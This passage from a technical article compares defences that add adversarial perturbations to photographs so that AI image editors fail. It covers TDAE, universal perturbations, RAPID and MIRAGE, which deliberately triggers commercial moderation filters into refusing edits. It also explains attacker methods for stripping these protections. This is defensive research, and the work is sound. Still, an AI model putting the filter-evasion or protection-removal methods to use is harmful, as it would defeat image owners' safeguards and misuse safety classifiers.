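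Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transferable Defense Against Malicious Image Edits*, used three of these editors as both backbone and target, with 100 portraits, landscapes and artworks. They edited each picture with and without protection. The table shows the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) between the two edits for the encoder attack. PSNR expresses the average pixel difference in decibels, and a lower value means that the protection changed the edit more. A PSNR of 20 corresponds to a typical difference of about 26 levels out of 255, and 16 to about 40.

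| Backbone | Target: InstructPix2Pix | Target: Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Target: Stable Diffusion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructPix2Pix | 16.15 (matched) | 16.84 | 20.76 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 16.83 | 16.02 (matched) | 20.72 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 18.50 | 16.63 | 18.14 (matched) |

Each column has one target, so differences within a column are fixed-target gaps. Two columns fit the explanation. On InstructPix2Pix, protection built on Stable Diffusion 1.4 came within 0.7 decibels of the matched result, while protection built on Stable Diffusion 3 fell 2.4 decibels short. On Stable Diffusion 3, protections built on the two backbones with the older encoder scored almost the same, about 2.6 decibels short of the matched result.

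The middle column doesn't fit the pattern, because protection built on Stable Diffusion 3 did slightly better on Stable Diffusion 1.4 than protection built on InstructPix2Pix. Version 1.4 rebuilds most of a picture from noise, so almost any small change to the input may alter its edits considerably. Comparing these scores with those for a random change of the same size would show how much the protection itself contributes.

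Two models with the same encoder should also yield the same protection, but the table has gaps of 0.7 and 0.8 decibels between them, probably from chance or from differences in how each editor prepares its input. A single difference of less than one decibel is therefore weak evidence in this experiment.

### TDAE: flatter solutions and changing prompts

Zhang and colleagues designed TDAE to keep images protected when the editing model changes. It is an add-on for existing protections such as PhotoGuard and changes their optimisation in two ways.

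TDAE's first technique searches for protective changes to the picture that still damage the edit badly when altered slightly. Another editor responds a little differently, so a protection without this property may fail there. In each round, TDAE computes the gradient of the damage, takes a tiny trial step along it and computes the gradient again. The difference between the two gradients shows how steeply the damage changes nearby, and TDAE subtracts a penalty for steepness. An earlier method estimated the steepness by averaging over many samples and took 71 seconds per round in one test, against 6.5 seconds for TDAE's version.

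Editors represent the same prompt by somewhat different numbers, and the second change accounts for this. Every few rounds, TDAE holds the picture fixed and adjusts the numbers that represent the prompt until the edit starts to work again. It then resumes changing the picture, now against the adjusted prompt. This protects the picture against a range of representations of the prompt.

The test that matters most for an owner builds the protection on Stable Diffusion 3 and tries it against InstructPix2Pix, which has a different encoder and denoiser. The table gives the PSNR for three protections with and without the add-on. Semantic Attack disrupts cross-attention. The encoder attack ignores the prompt, so the researchers could use only the flatness part of the add-on with it. The last column is calculated from their numbers.

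| Protection | Computed on InstructPix2Pix (matched) | Computed on Stable Diffusion 3 | Fixed-target gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic Attack | 16.57 | 18.60 | 2.03 |
| Semantic Attack with TDAE | 15.32 | 17.59 | 2.27 |
| PhotoGuard diffusion attack | 17.84 | 18.61 | 0.77 |
| PhotoGuard diffusion attack with TDAE | 16.79 | 17.33 | 0.54 |
| PhotoGuard encoder attack | 16.15 | 18.50 | 2.35 |
| PhotoGuard encoder attack with flatness | 15.49 | 17.77 | 2.28 |

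TDAE helped for all the protections and model pairs that Zhang and colleagues tried. With Semantic Attack, the typical pixel difference between the two edits rose from about 30 levels to 34. The protected photographs looked hardly any worse, with a PSNR against the originals of 34.4 dB instead of 34.7 dB. Improvements of about a decibel are small, but their consistency makes chance an unlikely explanation.

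TDAE made the protections stronger, though it did little to make them more transferable. It strengthened the matched protection about as much as the mismatched one, so the gap stayed about the same. But on LPIPS, a neural-network measure of visible difference that follows human judgement more closely than PSNR does, the gap widened for all three protections, from 0.051 to 0.072 for Semantic Attack.

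### One change for every photograph

To spare photo owners the computing, Lee and colleagues calculate one protective change on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with a budget of 10/255, and add it to every photograph. Adding it takes practically no time, and a phone could do it.

To find the change, they choose an unrelated subject, such as a tiger, and minimise the following quantity, averaged over 10,000 captioned pictures:

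|C(x + δ, "tiger") − C(tiger picture, "tiger")|² − |C(x + δ, caption) − C(x, caption)|²

C is the output of the denoiser's cross-attention layers for a given picture and text. The first part makes every protected picture produce the response that a picture of a real tiger would. The part after the minus sign pushes the response to the picture's own caption away from its original value. When the team used the footballer Ronaldo as the subject and asked the editor to change a picture of a bus, the editor produced an unrelated human figure.

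The researchers tested the change on 500 generated pictures, with two instructions for each kind of subject. Five of their measures (PSNR, LPIPS, SSIM, VIFp and FSIM) compare the edit of the protected picture with the edit of the original. SSIM compares patterns of brightness, contrast and texture, VIFp estimates how much visual information the two edits share, and FSIM compares edges and similar features. Protection should raise LPIPS and lower the other four.

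| Target | PSNR | SSIM | VIFp | FSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (matched) | 14.19 | 0.332 | 0.082 | 0.642 | 0.606 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 14.23 | 0.318 | 0.075 | 0.641 | 0.605 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 12.17 | 0.240 | 0.057 | 0.555 | 0.660 |
| InstructPix2Pix | 15.36 | 0.418 | 0.135 | 0.713 | 0.527 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 17.63 | 0.624 | 0.227 | 0.756 | 0.467 |

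The table's raw scores are as misleading as raw robust accuracy is for classifiers. The protection scores better on Stable Diffusion 2.0 than on the model it was built on, but version 2.0's edits stray further from the source picture even without protection.

A sixth measure, the similarity between the source and edited pictures according to OpenAI's CLIP model, has a baseline. Without protection it was 0.744 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 0.694 on version 2.0 and 0.810 on InstructPix2Pix. The next table, calculated from Lee and colleagues' figures, shows how far each protection lowered it. A larger drop means the edit kept less of the original. The PhotoGuard attacks had a larger budget, 16/255.

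| Target | PhotoGuard encoder attack | PhotoGuard diffusion attack | Universal change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (matched) | 0.067 | 0.082 | 0.071 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.080 | 0.068 | 0.068 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 0.088 | 0.066 | 0.078 |
| InstructPix2Pix | 0.036 | 0.022 | 0.081 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.035 | 0.045 | 0.048 |

All three protections kept most of their effect on the other early versions of Stable Diffusion but lost a good part of it on Stable Diffusion 3, where the universal change lost about a third. The encoder attack was only half as effective on InstructPix2Pix as on its own backbone, although the two models have the same encoder. This may be an artefact of the generated pictures, because on real photographs from ImageNet the same attack lowered the similarity by 0.103 on InstructPix2Pix and by only 0.062 on its own backbone.

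Protection also weakens on other models when the editor refills a masked part of a picture. DiffusionGuard, which is designed for this kind of edit, gave a PSNR of 18.1 on the version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 it was computed on and 25.8 on FLUX 1.0, a newer transformer model. The typical pixel difference between the edits of the protected and unprotected picture therefore fell from about 32 levels to 13. The PSNR for the universal change, which was computed without any masked editing, rose from 17.5 to 20.6.

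In a survey of 20 people, the universal change scored an average of 3.9 out of 5 for spoiling edits, compared with 2.5 for PhotoGuard's encoder attack and 2.2 for its diffusion attack. But 38% of votes picked it as conspicuous, compared with 27% for Semantic Attack. Because the pattern is the same for every photograph, it can't be concentrated in each one's busy areas, where it would be harder to see.

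Giving thousands of photographs the same pattern is also a risk. Someone who collects a thousand of them, all the same size, can average them to isolate the pattern and then subtract it. Averaging blurs the photographs into a smooth image with perhaps two levels of random variation at each pixel, while the pattern, at up to ten levels, remains. Lee and colleagues answer that their method can produce many different patterns, even for the same subject, but this helps only if few photographs share each one.

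Ordinary cleaning weakens the pattern as well. Protection lowered the CLIP similarity on Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 0.744 to 0.673. The similarity rose to 0.698 after JPEG compression and to 0.723 after "noisy upscaling", in which another model adds noise and redraws the picture at a higher resolution. Upscaling undid about 70% of the protection's effect. *Purify Once, Edit Freely*, a paper from March 2026, likewise reports that protections against editing can fail when the models involved differ from the one the owner used.

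### Several encoders at once

If protection weakens when the encoder changes, an obvious remedy is to compute it on several encoders together. LowKey did this for faces with four extractors. *RAPID* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tried it to stop competitors from copying an image-generation service. A competitor can send the service thousands of prompts, save the images and train a cheaper model on them. This is called distillation.

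Here the protector is the company that runs the generator, so it can build the protection into its own model. PhotoGuard would take about two minutes for each picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, far too long for an online service. RAPID instead retrains the service's decoder, so that every picture leaves the service already protected, with no extra time per picture. Each training step has four parts:

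1. Decode the same latent with the original decoder and with the one in training.
2. Pass both pictures through the frozen encoder of an open model, which serves as the backbone.
3. Adjust the decoder so that the two encodings move further apart, and so that the colours go wrong when the open model rebuilds the protected picture.
4. Penalise any visible difference between the two pictures from step 1.

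Step 3 includes a colour term because a large shift in the latent doesn't guarantee visible damage. A version that only pushed the encodings apart moved the latent further than RAPID did (115 units against 104) but damaged the rebuilt pictures less, because the backbone's decoder smoothed much of the shift away. The encoder attack may have the same weakness, since it works entirely on the latent.

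The main tests used matched conditions, in which the backbone's encoder came from SSD, a smaller relative of Stable Diffusion, and the imagined competitor also trained SSD. The service ran PixArt, another open generator. The competitor's copy scored 3.10 on QAlign, an automatic rating of picture quality, when trained on ordinary pictures of animal faces, and 1.59 when trained on protected ones. Its FID, which measures the distance between its pictures and the reference set, rose from 60 to 133. With PhotoGuard's objective built into the decoder instead, QAlign was 2.30. PhotoGuard normally fits a change to each picture, whereas one decoder has to steer every picture towards the same black target.

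The effect of protection built with a single encoder depended on which model the competitor trained. It lowered the QAlign score from 3.27 to 2.74 for PixArt, and from 4.31 to 3.45 for SDXL, the larger model that SSD derives from. Both models have encoders from the same family as SSD's. Wang and colleagues concede that protection from a single encoder transfers only to a limited degree to distant families.

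They then trained the decoder against several frozen encoders at once and tested it on two models, SSD and FLUX.2 Klein, a newer model with its own encoder. In the example pictures, both models produced distorted shapes and wrong colours. They report no scores for the ensemble, so it is unclear how large its advantage over a single encoder is, or whether covering FLUX.2 Klein weakened the protection on SSD.

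They also don't state how much computation the ensemble needs, but the procedure gives an idea. Every training step has to run each picture through each encoder and its decoder and compute gradients back through both, so that part of the work grows in proportion to the number of encoders. The finished decoder is no larger than before, and the service runs as fast as with one encoder. The ensemble is less favourable for a person protecting a single photograph, because the extra work is repeated for every picture. Protection against each encoder may also be weaker than with a change made for it alone, because the same small visible change has to disrupt all of them.

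Wang and colleagues argue that an ensemble can cover most open generators because these rely on a fairly small number of encoder families. An attacker can also exploit this by passing the protected pictures through another model's encoder and decoder before training. Using the Stable Diffusion 2.1 autoencoder this way raised the copy's QAlign score from 1.59 to 2.39, recovering about half of the quality lost to the protection.

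### Commercial editors

None of this covers the editors that most people use. OpenAI, Google and xAI do not publish their editing models, so an image owner cannot compute a protection on them or know which encoder they use. Searching for a protective change by sending trial pictures to the service would take thousands of attempts at 15 to 30 seconds each. Nasery, Kumar and colleagues (2026) estimate in *MIRAGE* that this would cost more than 50 dollars per picture.

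The MIRAGE team tested whether existing protections carry over to commercial editors. They protected 148 pictures, 48 of them photographs of people, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. For the methods that need a backbone model, they used FLUX.2 Klein, one of the best open editors at the time. They then sent the pictures to GPT-Image-2, Gemini 3.1 Flash Image and Grok Imagine. The table shows how often the edits failed. It also includes Square Attack, which needs no backbone and was run against OpenAI's public moderation tool, and MIRAGE, the team's own method.

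| Protection | Grok Imagine | Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | GPT-Image-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRAGE | 94.0% | 88.5% | 100.0% |
| TDAE | 7.4% | 12.2% | 14.2% |
| PhotoGuard, encoder version | 2.0% | 5.4% | 12.8% |
| BlurGuard | 2.0% | 8.8% | 9.5% |
| PhotoGuard, diffusion attack | 2.0% | 10.8% | 7.4% |
| Square Attack | 0.7% | 0.0% | 4.1% |

The same protections visibly damaged edits on FLUX.2 Klein, so they probably failed elsewhere because the model changed. The true effect on the commercial services may be even smaller than the low percentages suggest, because another AI model judged whether each edit had succeeded, and the services also fail at some edits of unprotected pictures. TDAE did best of the four methods that attack an editor, but about six out of seven edits of the images it protected still succeeded on GPT-Image-2.

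### Making the service refuse

MIRAGE targets the moderation filter in front of the editing model, not the model itself. Commercial services check each incoming picture for forbidden content, such as pornography or gore, and refuse to edit it if they find any. Nasery and colleagues change a harmless photograph so that the filter wrongly flags it, which they call false moderation. The refusal doesn't depend on the instruction, so the owner doesn't need to guess what edits someone might request.

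The filters are as private as the editors, so the method still works through stand-ins:

1. Read the services' published rules and choose a kind of content that all of them forbid. The team chose sexually explicit material and represented it with five pictures and three short texts.
2. Collect eight open models. Most of them are relatives of CLIP, which turn pictures and texts into lists of numbers that are similar when the meaning is similar. One is an open moderation model.
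3. Change the photograph over 5,000 small steps so that its list of numbers moves closer to those of the forbidden examples in all the models at once, and so that the moderation model's score rises.
4. At each step, use a shrunken copy of the whole photograph as well as small patches at full size, and apply random crops, blurring or JPEG compression, so that the change survives resizing and similar processing.

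A defence that triggers safety filters transfers more easily than one that disrupts the editing model. Every filter has to recognise roughly the same forbidden content, and general-purpose models represent such broad concepts similarly, whereas two editors may compress a picture in unrelated ways. Companies also have reason to set their filters strictly, because editing a forbidden picture can lead to lawsuits, which are worse for them than annoying a customer by refusing a harmless edit.

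The protection held up well against ordinary processing. All three services still refused all 48 test pictures after blurring, JPEG compression, halving the size or a simulated screenshot. Cropping the pictures square, as social networks do, and adding contrast and sharpening reduced refusals to between 73% and 77%.

At a budget of 16/255, the protected photographs have visible artefacts, and protecting one picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels takes 15 minutes on a data-centre graphics processor. The services refused between 75% and 90% of the pictures at 8/255, but only between 17% and 50% at 4/255.

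The defence has another drawback that these tests don't cover. A social network that uses a similar filter may reject the owner's upload or flag their account for sexual content. A false flag on a photograph of a child could have serious consequences. The owner also can't use commercial editors on that copy of the picture.

### What still depends on the open models

Gradient alignment between the backbone and the target mattered for classifiers. The corresponding factor here is how closely the eight open models resemble the hidden filter. The number of models makes a clear difference when the perturbation budget is small. The table shows refusals for the 48 photographs of people at a budget of 8/255.

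| Open models used | GPT-Image-2 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | Grok Imagine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 77.1% | 58.3% | 52.1% |
| 6 | 89.6% | 62.5% | 77.1% |
| 8 | 89.6% | 68.8% | 75.0% |

Going from four models to six helped much more than going from six to eight. One photograph accounts for two percentage points. At 16/255, even four models produced refusals about nine times out of ten. This is the best-documented case for using an ensemble among the editing protections, because Nasery and colleagues give scores for each ensemble size. They reduced the computation by randomly skipping some models in each step and estimating the missing gradients from earlier ones.

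The details of the method can matter more than the number of models. Removing the full-size patches cut Grok's refusals from 75% to 17% at the smaller budget. The choice of forbidden content also matters. With violent examples instead of sexual ones, Gemini refused only 2% of the pictures at 8/255, whereas Grok refused 62%. An image owner can find these differences only by testing, and OpenAI's public moderation tool was a poor predictor of refusals even by the company's own editor. Using the tool to choose among versions of a protected picture lowered Gemini's refusals from 75.0% to 68.8%.

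Attackers can use the open models too because they are public. In one test, the attacker ran the optimisation in reverse on four similar models, moving the picture away from the forbidden examples. Refusals fell to between 6% and 11%. The reversal damaged some pictures, and on GPT-Image-2 about half of the edits still failed because the person in the result no longer looked like the original. On the other two services the attack mostly succeeded. Removing the protection was also easier than adding it, since it took fewer steps.

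The companies can also change their filters at any time. Grok's refusals varied considerably between early and mid June 2026, and the team reran all its experiments on 10 June to get consistent figures. The protection on a photograph can therefore stop working after its owner has posted it, as happened with the face cloaks of 2020.

False moderation also does not protect a photograph from someone who runs an open editor without a filter. Nasery and colleagues therefore added PhotoGuard's objective to their own, with FLUX.2 Klein as the backbone. In their example pictures, the commercial services refused the photograph and FLUX.2 Klein produced a damaged edit. To damage the edit, the owner again has to guess which open editor the attacker will use.
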